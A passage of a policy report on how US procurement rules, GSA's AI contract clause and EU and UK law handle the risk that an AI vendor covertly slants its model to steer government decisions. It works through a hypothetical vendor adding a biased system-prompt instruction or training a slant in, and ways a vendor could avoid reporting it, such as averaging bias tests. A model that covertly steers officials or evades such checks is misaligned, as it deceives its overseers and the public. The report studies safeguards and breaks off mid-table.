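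An agency could measure the effect on its own staff. It could take an old rule whose comment period has closed, prepare one balanced summary of the comments and one deliberately slanted one, and give each to a different group of staff who did not work on the rule. Any difference between the groups' recommendations would help the agency estimate how far a slanted summary moves its staff. It could repeat the test with reviewers to see how many of the slanted summary's omissions they catch.

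## Do conflict-of-interest rules cover a vendor whose model gives advice?

An agency could avoid some of this risk by not using a company's model on decisions in which it has a stake. US procurement rules already require officials to check contractors for conflicts of interest. As written, the rules fit the liability example well, but officials are used to applying them to consultants rather than software. An attempt to modernise the rules has been unfinished since January 2025.

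### What vendors have at stake

In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Soon afterwards the General Services Administration announced that civilian agencies could buy the same companies' chatbots for a dollar or less per agency. The vendors can't profit at that price, so they presumably hope that officials will come to depend on the products and pay more for them later.

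Decisions about regulation could matter more to developers than any of these contracts, because a liability rule would affect every product they sell. Antitrust cases can matter as much. In August 2024 the Justice Department won a ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. The remedies a judge ordered a year later also limit the deals Google can make to distribute Gemini, which other parts of the federal government use every day.

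The companies disagree on some policies. Anthropic has publicly supported strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips and also releases its own models, has fought them.

Lobbying spending is a rough measure of how much companies care about government decisions. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta spent more than $26 million, though much of Meta's lobbying concerned subjects other than AI.

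They and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. By then Meta had set aside about $65 million, mostly for state races. Elon Musk's donations to Republicans, mentioned earlier, are larger than all of these combined.

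This spending is legal and mostly public. It shows that the companies expect government decisions to be worth a great deal to them, and US procurement law treats such an interest as a reason for caution even when nobody suspects wrongdoing. It doesn't show that any of these companies would slant a model, and a company that can openly pay lobbyists may have less reason to take that risk.

### How the US rule works

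Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). *Safeguarding the Homeland*, Tillipman's (2024) testimony to a Senate committee, sets out the FAR's definition of an organizational conflict of interest. A company has one if its other activities or relationships leave it "unable or potentially unable to render impartial assistance or advice", might impair its objectivity in the contract work, or give it an unfair competitive advantage. Because the definition includes "potentially" and "might", an agency doesn't have to prove that any advice was biased.

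Lawyers sort these conflicts into three types, and an AI model could give rise to any of them:

- **Biased ground rules:** a contractor helps to write the terms of a competition that it could then enter. This might happen if officials used Gemini to draft the specifications for an AI system and Google then bid to supply it.
- **Unequal access to information:** a contractor sees nonpublic material that would help it win a later contract, such as a rival's prices in a document that an official has pasted into a chatbot.
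- **Impaired objectivity:** a contractor's outside interests give it a reason to offer biased advice, as Vendor A's interest in the liability rule does.

The contracting officer, who signs the contract for the government, is responsible for finding and resolving these conflicts. *Subpart 9.5* (2026), the part of the FAR that covers them, requires her to look for potential conflicts as early as possible and to "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" the significant ones before awarding the contract. She can avoid a conflict by excluding the company or changing the work so that the conflict doesn't arise. She can mitigate it by keeping the company but giving the sensitive tasks to another firm. If neither is practical, the agency's head or a senior designee can waive the rule in writing, on the ground that applying it would not be in the government's interest.

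The officer has to document her judgement only when she finds a substantive issue. If the file contains nothing about conflicts, an outsider can't tell whether she considered the question and dismissed it or never thought about it.

A losing bidder can challenge a contracting officer's decision at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. A 2006 case brought by the engineering firm Alion resembles the AI problem. The Defense Department had hired ITT for engineering advice on the use of radio frequencies. ITT also made equipment that depended on those frequencies, so its advice could affect its own sales and those of its competitors. GAO upheld Alion's protest because the department had underestimated how much of the work the conflict affected. The department then did a fuller analysis and relied on a plan for other firms to do the affected tasks, and GAO let the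 award stand. Alion never had to show that ITT had given bad advice or intended to.

But only actual or prospective bidders can bring these protests. In the liability example, a rival AI company could protest the purchase of Vendor A's model, but people injured by AI systems could not, even though a slanted summary would hurt them most.

Contracting officers also depend on companies to disclose their own interests. The FAR has no standard clause requiring this, so agencies have written their own. The Commerce Department's clause, which Tillipman quotes, requires contractors to disclose any facts that might lead "a reasonably prudent person" to question their impartiality. A company that hides such facts can lose the contract or face prosecution for false statements. It can also be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. These penalties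 might deter a vendor from concealing its stake in a rule, but only if the contract contains a disclosure clause.

### McKinsey and the 2022 Act

The best-known recent case involved human consultants. In April 2022 the House Committee on Oversight and Reform reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked on related subjects for both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and makers of opioid painkillers, in some cases at the same time. The FDA had given McKinsey contracts worth more than $140 million since 2008. The firm's other clients included Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and the committee found that McKinsey had not disclosed the conflict to the FDA.

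McKinsey said it had never advised the FDA on particular drugs or on opioid policy. In December 2024 it agreed to pay $650 million to settle federal criminal and civil cases over its work for Purdue. Part of the civil settlement concerned its failure to tell the FDA that it was working for Purdue and the agency at the same time.

Congress responded to the scandal in December 2022 with the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act. The act required the FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the regulation, to define the three types of conflict, give examples and provide standard clauses. The examples had to include a consulting firm that lets the same employees work for a regulator and for a company it regulates. This arrangement is normal for an AI model. The same version of ChatGPT can help a company's lawyer write a comment on a proposed rule and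 then help an official analyse it.

Tillipman, who testified about both McKinsey and the Act, thought the existing rules were badly out of date. They are in the part of the FAR about contractors' qualifications, not the part about improper business practices, and she said this had led some officials to treat a conflict review as a formality. She also criticised the lack of guidance on how to mitigate a conflict.

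The FAR Council published its proposal in January 2025. One of the proposal's examples of impaired objectivity, quoted by the law firm Schwabe, closely matches Vendor A's position. In the example, a contractor helps an agency develop "policies or regulatory procedures" that may later govern the contractor itself.

But the proposal's exemptions would probably exclude many AI purchases. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) explains that the new rules would cover commercial services but not commercial products, because Congress was mainly concerned with services such as consulting and agencies buy services more often. Services made up 61% of the larger contracts awarded under commercial procedures in fiscal year 2023. The proposal also exempts purchases below the simplified acquisition threshold, now generally $350,000. A chatbot sold for a dollar per agency would be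 well below that, unless officials counted the value of the wider agreement through which they bought it.

Even if a purchase was not exempt, the proposed text quoted by Schwabe would not allow a conflict finding based on an allegation that a contractor "could theoretically act in bad faith." This seems reasonable, because otherwise a losing bidder could make that allegation against any winner. Covert steering is a form of bad faith, so a rival could not object merely that Vendor A might secretly retrain its model. The rival would have to point to Vendor A's financial interest in the rule, which is easy to document.

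### Which text applies in December 2026

The January 2025 proposal is not in force. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole FAR. According to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, the Council first issued interim versions of each part and is now turning them into formal rules. The interim version of Part 3, on business practices, left out the proposal. The Council said it would deal with the proposal separately, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*.

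The old conflict rules therefore still apply. *FAR Overhaul*, the interim version of Part 9, repeats Subpart 9.5 almost word for word, with changes such as "must" for "shall". Defense Department contracting officers have had to use that version since 17 February 2026. Nearly all other agencies use the interim texts too, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The Council proposed a formal rule for Part 9 on 18 September and took comments until 19 October, but it has given no date for a final version.

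| | Text in force | January 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial products | Covered | Exempt |
| Commercial services | Covered | Covered above the simplified acquisition threshold |
| Vendor's duty to disclose its interests | Depends on the agency's own clauses | A standard clause, if the officer expects a possible conflict |
| Commercial suppliers to the vendor | Depend on the agency's own clauses | Exempt |
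| Impaired objectivity that remains after mitigation | Needs a waiver | The officer may accept it if the benefits outweigh a manageable risk |

For commercial software, the old text, Subpart 9.5, is broader than its proposed replacement because it is "not limited to any particular kind of acquisition". But it lists consulting, management support and technical evaluation among the contracts where conflicts are more likely, and a contracting officer who relies on that list will not think of a chatbot subscription.

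Other parts of the rewrite may make a review even less likely. Schwabe reports that a proposal from June 2026 would have officers look first for commercial products and services on existing government-wide contracts. An agency can buy from these quickly because another agency has already negotiated the terms, but the official who negotiated them could not have known about the liability rule. Under the June proposals, any FAR section that no statute requires would also expire after four years unless the Council renewed it. The 2022 Act probably protects the basic conflict rules from expiring, but perhaps not all of their details.

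### Would the rule catch Vendor A?

If Vendor A offered to send 20 of its own employees to read the 40,000 comments, summarise them and draft options for the agency's leaders, any contracting officer would see the conflict of interest. Vendor A's model does the same work, but whether the rule treats it the same way depends partly on whether the model's output counts as the company's assistance or advice.

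The FAR's definition of advisory services includes "information, advice, opinions, alternatives, analyses, evaluations, recommendations", according to Tillipman. A memo that summarises the comments and sets out three options contains most of these. Vendor A could answer that it sells software, that none of its employees read the comments, and that the agency's staff wrote the questions and decided what to do with the answers. A total in a spreadsheet is not usually regarded as budget advice from the company that made the software. The FAR has also traditionally excluded routine information technology services from its category of advisory services.

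A spreadsheet is a weak comparison because a user can check the sum and Microsoft has no view about what it should be. Vendor A decides, through training, how its model weighs one argument against another. The definition of a conflict also covers a company's objectivity in performing the contract work, whether or not the result is called advice. Vendor A's lawyers would argue that the contract work is keeping the software running, which requires no objectivity. GAO and the courts don't seem to have settled the question.

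The review can also come too early. The contracting officer looks for conflicts in a planned purchase, but the agency may have bought Vendor A's chatbot as general office software a year before it proposed the liability rule, when there was little to find. The conflict arose when someone on the rulemaking team pasted the comments into the chatbot. That person was not making a purchase and had no reason to call the contracting officer.

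The January 2025 proposal includes a clause requiring contractors to report conflicts that arise after the award. The clause would help if Vendor A knew what the agency was using the model for. But the agency may have chosen a government cloud or an isolated network so that Vendor A can't read its prompts, and then Vendor A would not know that it had a conflict to report.

If the officer did ask about Vendor A's interests, she could find the answer herself. Subpart 9.5 directs her to look for information inside the government first, and Vendor A's comment on the liability rule would be among the 40,000 comments.

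The case is clearer when an agency uses a model to make purchasing decisions. Subpart 9.5 forbids hiring a contractor to evaluate its own bids, or those of its competitors, without safeguards for objectivity. An agency that had ChatGPT score bids for an AI contract would come close to this if OpenAI or a competitor had bid. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* reported in October 2026 that no federal acquisition rule covered agencies' use of AI in evaluating bids.

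Subpart 9.5 also gives the example of a contractor that helps a regulator build a system for licence applications and process them. The contractor should not consult for any of the applicants during that work or for a reasonable time afterwards. If the Commerce Department used Vendor A's model to help sort applications for chip exports, the same reasoning would require Vendor A to stop serving any company that applied. Vendor A could not realistically comply by turning down a few clients, as a consulting firm can, because it sells to nearly everyone.

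### Integrators and firewalls

The agency might not buy from Vendor A directly. If an integrator wins the contract and builds a comment-sorting tool on Vendor A's model, the integrator may have no interest in AI liability and could truthfully say so. The contract's wording determines whether it must also disclose Vendor A's interest. The Commerce Department's clause applies to "all subcontractors", but an integrator that uses the model through an ordinary commercial API may regard Vendor A as a supplier, like its electricity company, rather than a subcontractor.

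The January 2025 proposal would make this gap official, since its clauses would not extend to subcontracts for commercial products or services. Its definition of a conflict includes a company's affiliates, but Vendor A is not an affiliate of the integrator unless they share ownership or control. As a partial remedy, the proposal would let a contracting officer list the kinds of industry relationship that bidders must disclose. The list could include "any company whose AI model will be used in the work", but few officers would think to add this without guidance.

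Companies often deal with conflicts by building a firewall, which keeps employees on one side of the business from sharing information with those on the other. Firewalls work best against unequal access to information and are much less effective against impaired objectivity, as GAO explained in a 1995 case brought by the insurer Aetna. A consulting firm was helping the Defense Department evaluate bids for a health-care contract while its sister company was a proposed subcontractor to one of the bidders. GAO held that separating the two groups of employees did not solve the problem, because the financial interest belonged to the organisation as a whole.

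A firewall would be even weaker if Vendor A had built a slant into its model's weights. The engineers already know that their employer dislikes strict liability, even if the company forbids its lobbyists to talk to them. The same weights may serve thousands of customers, so there might be no separate government team to isolate. Giving the agency its own copy of the model would not remove the slant.

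The January 2025 proposal suggests some alternatives, including seeking advice from more than one contractor. Comparing two developers' models might work well for chip exports, because the developers disagree. It might help less with the liability rule, because both companies would probably prefer the safe harbour. The proposal also suggests writing the contract so that the work needs no subjective judgement. For example, the agency could use Vendor A's model to find duplicate comments, but not to decide which comments are significant.

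### Personal conflicts and Musk

Different rules cover personal conflicts. A federal criminal law bars officials from taking part in particular matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, and these can include a rule aimed at a single industry. An official who owned $50,000 of Vendor A's shares would normally have to stay out of the liability rule, but a replacement who owned no shares could use Vendor A's model to work on it.

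Musk had both kinds of conflict. From January to May 2025 he led DOGE as a temporary federal employee while controlling xAI. The criminal law applied to him, but the White House said he would decide for himself when to step aside, and his financial disclosure was confidential. In May 2025 Reuters reported that his team was using a customised version of xAI's Grok to analyse government data and had encouraged the Department of Homeland Security to use it. The department denied that DOGE had pushed its staff towards any particular product. The main legal question would have been whether Musk took part in any decision about the government's use of Grok, and no public finding shows that he did.

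Musk's duty to recuse himself ended when he left the government, about six weeks before the Pentagon awarded xAI its contract. By the time of the award, only the rules on organizational conflicts could have covered his company's interests, and those applied only if a contracting officer saw Grok as a source of advice.

The FAR also has rules on personal conflicts among contractors' employees, but they cover only people who do purchasing work for the government, such as drafting specifications or evaluating bids. A model that does this work isn't an employee, and although the engineer who writes its system prompt is one, writing a prompt probably doesn't count as evaluating a bid.

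### European and British rules

The EU's 2014 procurement directive, much like the rule on impaired objectivity, lets a public buyer reject a company whose conflicting interests could harm its performance of the contract. However, the directive's main article on conflicts concerns people who help run the purchase and have an interest in who wins.

In 2020, the European Commission hired the investment firm BlackRock to study how banking rules could take account of environmental and social risks, although BlackRock invests in banks and in companies that the rules could affect. The European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for not examining the conflict more rigorously, but did not find maladministration, partly because the rules gave officials so little guidance. She also noted that BlackRock's bid was unusually low, about half the maximum price, and could be seen as an attempt to gain influence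 over an area that mattered to its clients. Officials might likewise ask whether a vendor that sells them a chatbot for a dollar is trying to gain influence.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, requires public bodies to identify conflicts of interest, take reasonable steps to mitigate them and prepare a written assessment. It treats managing a contract as part of the procurement, so officials must keep conflicts under review after signing. They then have a chance to notice that a vendor has gained an interest in something its model is working on, which the American text does not clearly provide. But the British duty mainly concerns the interests of people acting for the public body, and Vendor A might not count as one merely because officials use its software.

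### Should agencies stretch the rule to cover models?

The best reason to apply the American rule to models is that it doesn't require an agency to find a slant in a model's answers or prove who intended it. Earlier sections described how hard the first is and how much harder the second is. An agency can tell whether a company would benefit from a regulation by reading the regulation. One of the two principles behind Subpart 9.5 is preventing "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment", and Vendor A has such roles whether it uses consultants or a model.

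Stretching the rule to cover a model's advice could also produce absurd results. Subpart 9.5 generally bars a contractor that "assists in preparing" a work statement from supplying what the agency then buys. If every use of Gemini counted as assistance from Google, one official who asked it to tidy up a paragraph might disqualify Google from a large contract. The subpart makes an exception when more than one contractor helped, so Google would presumably be eligible again if a second official had used ChatGPT on the same work statement. Losing bidders would search agencies' chat records for grounds to protest.

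Disclosure might also achieve little, because every large developer would report that it sells AI and has a stake in AI regulation, which the agency already knows. Excluding all of these developers could leave the agency without a capable model, so officials would request waivers until waivers became routine. The January 2025 proposal is meant to prevent this by forbidding waivers for a whole class of contracts, but it would also give contracting officers a new option of accepting a "manageable" risk, which would be easier than getting a waiver. They would have to judge whether the agency's checks on the model were good enough, and most have no training in that.

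A narrower rule, based on how officials recuse themselves, seems more workable. It would apply when staff use a model rather than when the agency buys it, and only to decisions that would substantially affect the developer. Agencies could keep using Vendor A's chatbot for letters, travel and most regulations. For the few remaining matters, they would record which models staff used and not let an affected developer's model choose the evidence or draft the options. AI-specific contract terms, discussed in the next section, could require vendors to name the developer and give notice of changes, but the agency would still have to decide when to stop using the model.

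The agency with the liability rule may have no disinterested model to use instead, and would then need people to read the comments. At five minutes per comment, five people would take roughly a month to read the 10,000 that remain after duplicates are removed.

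## What must AI vendors tell government buyers about changes to a model?

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates deals that other agencies can use. Since 19 October 2026, its new contracts for language models have had to include a clause on model changes. A vendor that finds a change has made its model significantly more biased must tell the government within seven days. The vendor largely decides whether a change is serious enough to report. The clause grew out of a presidential order about political bias and is less suited to bias that serves a vendor's financial interests.

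### From the "woke AI" order to a contract clause

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires models to be "ideologically neutral" and "truth-seeking". It forbids developers to deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality requirement by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or test results. The order therefore allows a slant if it is disclosed. But its main example of a slant is diversity, equity and inclusion, and a model that favours the liability rule its developer prefers might not count as ideological.

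In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued a memo, M-26-04, on how agencies should apply the order. Under the memo, agencies must obtain four things for each language model they buy: an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document (a summary of the model's training, abilities and limits), guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies that want more detail may also request other disclosures, including system-level prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes made by companies between the developer and the agency. If Vendor A told its model to list the safe harbour first, that instruction would probably be in a system-level prompt, which the agency sees only if it asks. Vendor A could also change the prompt the day after disclosing it.

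GSA published the first draft of a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The draft would have barred models from refusing work because of a vendor's discretionary policies, which was close to the point in dispute with Anthropic. It would also have required vendors to document known biases on request, including "commercial, political, or personal considerations", which would have covered a slant towards the vendor's own interests.

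A second draft followed on 17 June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that it no longer mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion, but listed ways someone might introduce a slant: the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved sources, system prompts and other settings. These are most of the points where Vendor A could intervene. The draft also let vendors withhold trade secrets from the required documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA asked commenters about changes that could "covertly affect" a model's output, but only in connection with foreign ownership, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

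GSA issued the final version in late September as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final version drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and instead requires vendors to use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. A vendor that deliberately slants its model therefore no longer breaks a specific ban, although it would struggle to describe the slant as a reasonable effort at objectivity.

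### What the final clause requires

The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and document tools in which a language model is an important feature and processes government data. It overrides the vendor's terms of service where the two conflict, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It does not cover purchases outside GSA's contracts or models that a contractor uses only internally. Contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts.

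The technology blogger Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes the provisions on changes and testing in most detail. With the accounts by Wiley and Will, they come to this:

| Subject | What the vendor must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | Report a material change within seven calendar days if it materially increases bias, weakens guardrails or makes answers less truthful | The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change |
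| New versions | Give access to the old and new models together, for 30 days before a major change of version or 15 before a minor one | "Reasonable efforts" only |
| Government tests | Provide tools for testing the system as government staff actually use it | "Best efforts" only, and the government needs its own tests |
| Intermediate steps | Summarise recorded steps, such as which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved | Only steps that the system performs and records |
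| Suspension | Let the government stop using the model at any time | Does not correct work already done |
| Breaches of the clause | Report a material violation within 72 hours | Depends on the vendor admitting it |

The right to test the system as deployed matters because the same model can behave differently in different settings. GPT and Grok, for example, gave voting advice through their APIs but not in the chat apps. A test of Vendor A's public chatbot might miss an instruction that the vendor had added only for one agency.

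The records of intermediate steps could be useful too. They might show that every question about liability went to a different model, or that the search software had stopped retrieving comments from injured people. But Zava quotes the clause as saying that these summaries are "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so they would not show why a model called the safe harbour "targeted". The vendor's software also writes them, so an agency has to trust that it records the steps accurately.

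### What Vendor A would have to report

Suppose Vendor A adds "give the costs of compliance first" to its system prompt for questions about liability. The notice would have to describe the change, its purpose, how Vendor A evaluated it and any negative effects it found. If Vendor A made the change to win a favourable rule, an honest notice would admit this, so a company steering on purpose would not send one.

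The duty could still deter Vendor A if someone might find out about the instruction, because staying silent would be a breach of contract. If the agency later found the instruction, it could end the contract without having to show how much the slant had changed the rule. Vendor A might also face a False Claims Act case if it had billed the government while hiding the breach. An engineer asked to keep quiet would know that the company was breaking a written promise, and might be more willing to report it.

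Vendor A could more easily convince itself that the change was too small to report. As Will quotes it, the clause applies to a "material change that materially increases" output bias, so Vendor A can decide that either the change or the increase is not material. A company that tests for bias would probably average the results over many subjects. If one question in 2,000 concerned AI liability and the answers to those questions went from neutral to completely slanted, the average would move by only 0.05% of the scale. Vendor A could truthfully report that its standard test showed no meaningful change. The contracting officer may disagree that the change was too small to report, but only if she learns of it.

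In its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), the trade group ACT asked GSA to base the test for a material change on risk. That could help if the risk depended on what the agency used the model for. A change in how the model ranks comments on an AI rule would then count as material even if it made no difference to anyone drafting travel memos. But the vendor would have to know how the agency used the model, as with conflicts of interest that arise after an award.

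The final clause is meant to limit what vendors learn from government use. It protects records that reveal an agency's nonpublic activities or priorities, and the March draft explicitly barred vendors from using government data to inform their business strategy. These rules make it riskier for Vendor A to look through the agency's prompts and time a change to the model around what it finds. They don't stop Vendor A from slanting answers for every customer who asks about AI liability, because that doesn't require information from the agency's use.

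A slant that was there when the agency signed the contract isn't a change either. If Vendor A had trained its model from the start to describe strict liability unfavourably, it would have nothing to report under the seven-day rule. The agency would have to rely on its own tests and on the vendor's promise of reasonable efforts.

### A week can be too long

The seven days start when the vendor identifies the problem, which can be weeks after the change, as with the 2025 bugs in Claude. A vendor that starts withdrawing a bad update within days, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o, could fix the fault before sending the notice and still meet the deadline.

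A model can sort 40,000 comments in an afternoon, so a notice sent a week after a change would reach the agency when the sorting was already finished. An agency writing a regulation may be able to recover, because it usually works on the regulation for months and could run the comments again. It would need to know when the change took effect, but Zava's list of what the notice contains doesn't include that date. It is much harder to undo the effects of an intelligence briefing that a minister or general has already acted on.

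People who read the first summary also remember it. In the autocomplete experiments, warning people afterwards did not undo the shift in their opinions, so an official who learns a week later that a memo was slanted may still hold the opinion it encouraged, even after discarding the memo. Someone who has not read the first version should therefore review the new one.

Both drafts would have required 30 days' advance notice of some changes. In the March draft, these included planned changes to the list of AI systems used in the work and adding a service provider. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026) describes a similar duty in the June draft for some material changes. Neither Zava nor Will mentions an advance notice requirement in the final clause, apart from the period of access to a successor model.

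A general duty of advance notice would have drawbacks, because vendors sometimes need to fix a security hole within hours, and an agency that received notices for every small adjustment would soon stop reading them. Neither drawback applies to a planned change in how a model discusses a regulation that binds its maker. GSA could require advance notice of such changes while exempting emergencies.

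The evaluation period for a new model is an agency's best chance to spot a slant before staff rely on it, provided the agency has suitable tests ready. For example, it could give the old and new versions the same 300 strong comments on strict liability and compare the summaries.

### When the integrator does not control the model

An agency often buys from an integrator that can see little more of the model than the agency can. The June draft addressed this by extending duties to the whole supply chain. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, those duties would have reached developers and operators that had no direct contract with the government.

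Companies in different parts of the AI supply chain each wanted GSA to hold someone else responsible. Palantir, which builds other companies' models into its software, called it "irrational" to make a platform provider answer for models it does not control. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) asked GSA to limit the clause to developers. Nvidia, which publishes model weights for anyone to download, objected that a publisher may never see government data. All three had a point, because an integrator can't report a change that the developer hides from it, and a company that posts weights online doesn't know who is using them.

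GSA largely sided with Nvidia. Under the final clause, the duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them and remains responsible for carrying out the clause. If an outside provider decides to retire a model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of learning of the decision and use best efforts to get access to the replacement.

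This works reasonably well if an integrator sends the agency's comments to Vendor A's API, because Vendor A then handles the data and takes on the duties. It works less well if the integrator runs a copy of Vendor A's weights on an isolated network. Vendor A then never handles the data, so it may not count as a subcontractor under the definition in Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The arrangement that best protects the agency's secrets could therefore release Vendor A from the duty to report a slant in the next version. A contracting officer could close this gap by requiring the integrator to get the same promises from Vendor A in a private contract.

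### What EU law requires of the developer

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers whether or not they have a contract with the government buyer. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Developers must also keep that information up to date. In the American example, this would help the integrator, which has to answer for a model it did not make.

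Developers must also keep technical documentation that covers the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is designed to optimise for. A developer that had trained its model to favour a safe harbour would have to leave this out or lie about it. Regulators can request the documentation, but an agency that only uses the model has no general right to see it. The Act also does not require developers to notify every buyer within seven days, or any other fixed period, when they find more bias.

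The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, including some used in policing, public benefits, courts and elections. Their providers must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. A tool that summarises comments on a liability rule doesn't clearly fall into any listed category, even though the rule might affect millions of people. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for defence or national security.

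The Act comes closer to banning covert steering where it forbids AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A deliberately slanted briefing might qualify, but a regulator would have to prove that it substantially impaired the officials' ability to decide and that significant harm was likely. Shifting a few comments into the wrong category might never meet that standard.

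The March draft of the American clause would have made vendors disclose whether they had modified a model to comply with any foreign or commercial rules. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) gives the EU's AI Act as an example. Vendors would have had to disclose a change made to satisfy European regulators even if it did not make the model more biased.

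### Should the government write special terms for commercial AI?

Since 1994, US law has required agencies buying commercial products to use, as far as practicable, only contract terms that are legally required or customary in the market. The aim is to let the government buy what everyone else buys, at similar prices. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir argued the June draft was "fundamentally incompatible" with customary practice. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) made a similar objection on behalf of contractors.

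The 2025 executive order requires agencies to put neutrality terms in their contracts. That justifies a promise of objectivity, but the order does not mention a seven-day notice or a 30-day trial of new models. GSA can better defend its terms by pointing out that some are already close to what vendors do. Zava notes that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and recommends that private companies copy GSA's terms. A duty to report increased bias is less common, but government buyers, unlike most private customers, may use a model to help decide how the law will treat the company that made it.

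Compliance may also be expensive, particularly for small firms that resell or build on a large developer's model and cannot make that developer cooperate. In their comments, companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts. An agency could then use the same model without any of these protections. These are reasons to keep the duties few and clear, but a vendor that already tests its models for bias could send the results to a customer without much expense.

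One of GSA's concessions was to cap what a vendor must pay towards removing its model if the government ends a contract because of a breach. The cap is 25% of the value of the affected order, so it would be 25 cents on a one-dollar order for a chatbot. The vendor would worry far more about losing future business or facing a fraud case.

### When the government judges neutrality

The vendor bases its notice on its own evaluation, so the government's right to run its own tests is an important safeguard. But the government also has political aims, and it can threaten to stop using a model that fails them. The final clause allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". It also lets the government suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the performance problem.

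Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* criticised the March draft for giving no standard to separate ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The draft also let the government keep its tests secret. Secrecy prevents vendors from training their models on the test questions, but a vendor that fails may not be able to tell whether its model was biased or an official merely disliked the answers. The vendor's safest course would be to guess what officials want to hear and move the model in that direction, even without an order to do so.

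In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she wants the government to evaluate models for bias but worries that "ideological" could become a code for content officials have decided to punish. The title quotes Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, who welcomed the removal of most references to the order's "unbiased AI principles". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the remaining text left officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor", though less than earlier drafts did.

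Publishing the tests after use would reduce this danger, because outsiders could see whether officials had asked equally hard questions about policies they liked and disliked. The agency would have to write new questions each time, but that is a small burden compared with leaving vendors to guess.

The clause offers even less protection when officials themselves ask for the slant. Vendor A's notices go to the contracting officer, so neither the people who commented on the liability rule nor the court reviewing it would automatically see them. If a senior official asked Vendor A to make its summaries more favourable to the administration's proposal, the company might say the change made them more objective.

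Officials can also steer a tool without the vendor's help. In 2025 DOGE staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development developed SweetREX, which uses commercial AI to find regulations that no statute requires and to help draft their repeal. If the staff running such a tool told it to treat every consumer protection as unnecessary, the model's vendor would have no change to report. People affected by the repeal would have to seek the instructions through a records request or a lawsuit.

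## Do fixed model versions and published prompts prevent hidden changes?

An agency can insist on one fixed version of a model, a practice called model pinning, and ask to see the model's prompts (its instructions) rather than wait for the vendor to report changes. Pinning stops ordinary upgrades from changing the answers, but the vendor still controls most of the software around the model and decides how long the version stays available. Published prompts let an agency check one of the easiest places to slant a model, but they are incomplete.

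### What a version name fixes

An agency's software sends the name of a model with every question. Some names always refer to the same version, while others, known as aliases, refer to whichever version is newest. On OpenAI's API, "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" refers to one dated version of GPT-4.1, and "chat-latest" refers to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the model behind "chat-latest" on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November, according to its *Changelog*. An agency that used "chat-latest" to sort comments all autumn would have used three versions without changing its own software.

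Buyers can't always tell from a model's name whether it is a fixed version or an alias. Anthropic stopped putting dates in the names of fixed versions with the Claude 4.6 generation, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version, but the older "claude-opus-4-5" is an alias. In May 2026, Google listed "gemini-2.5-pro" on its cloud service as both a stable version and an alias that updates automatically.

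| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
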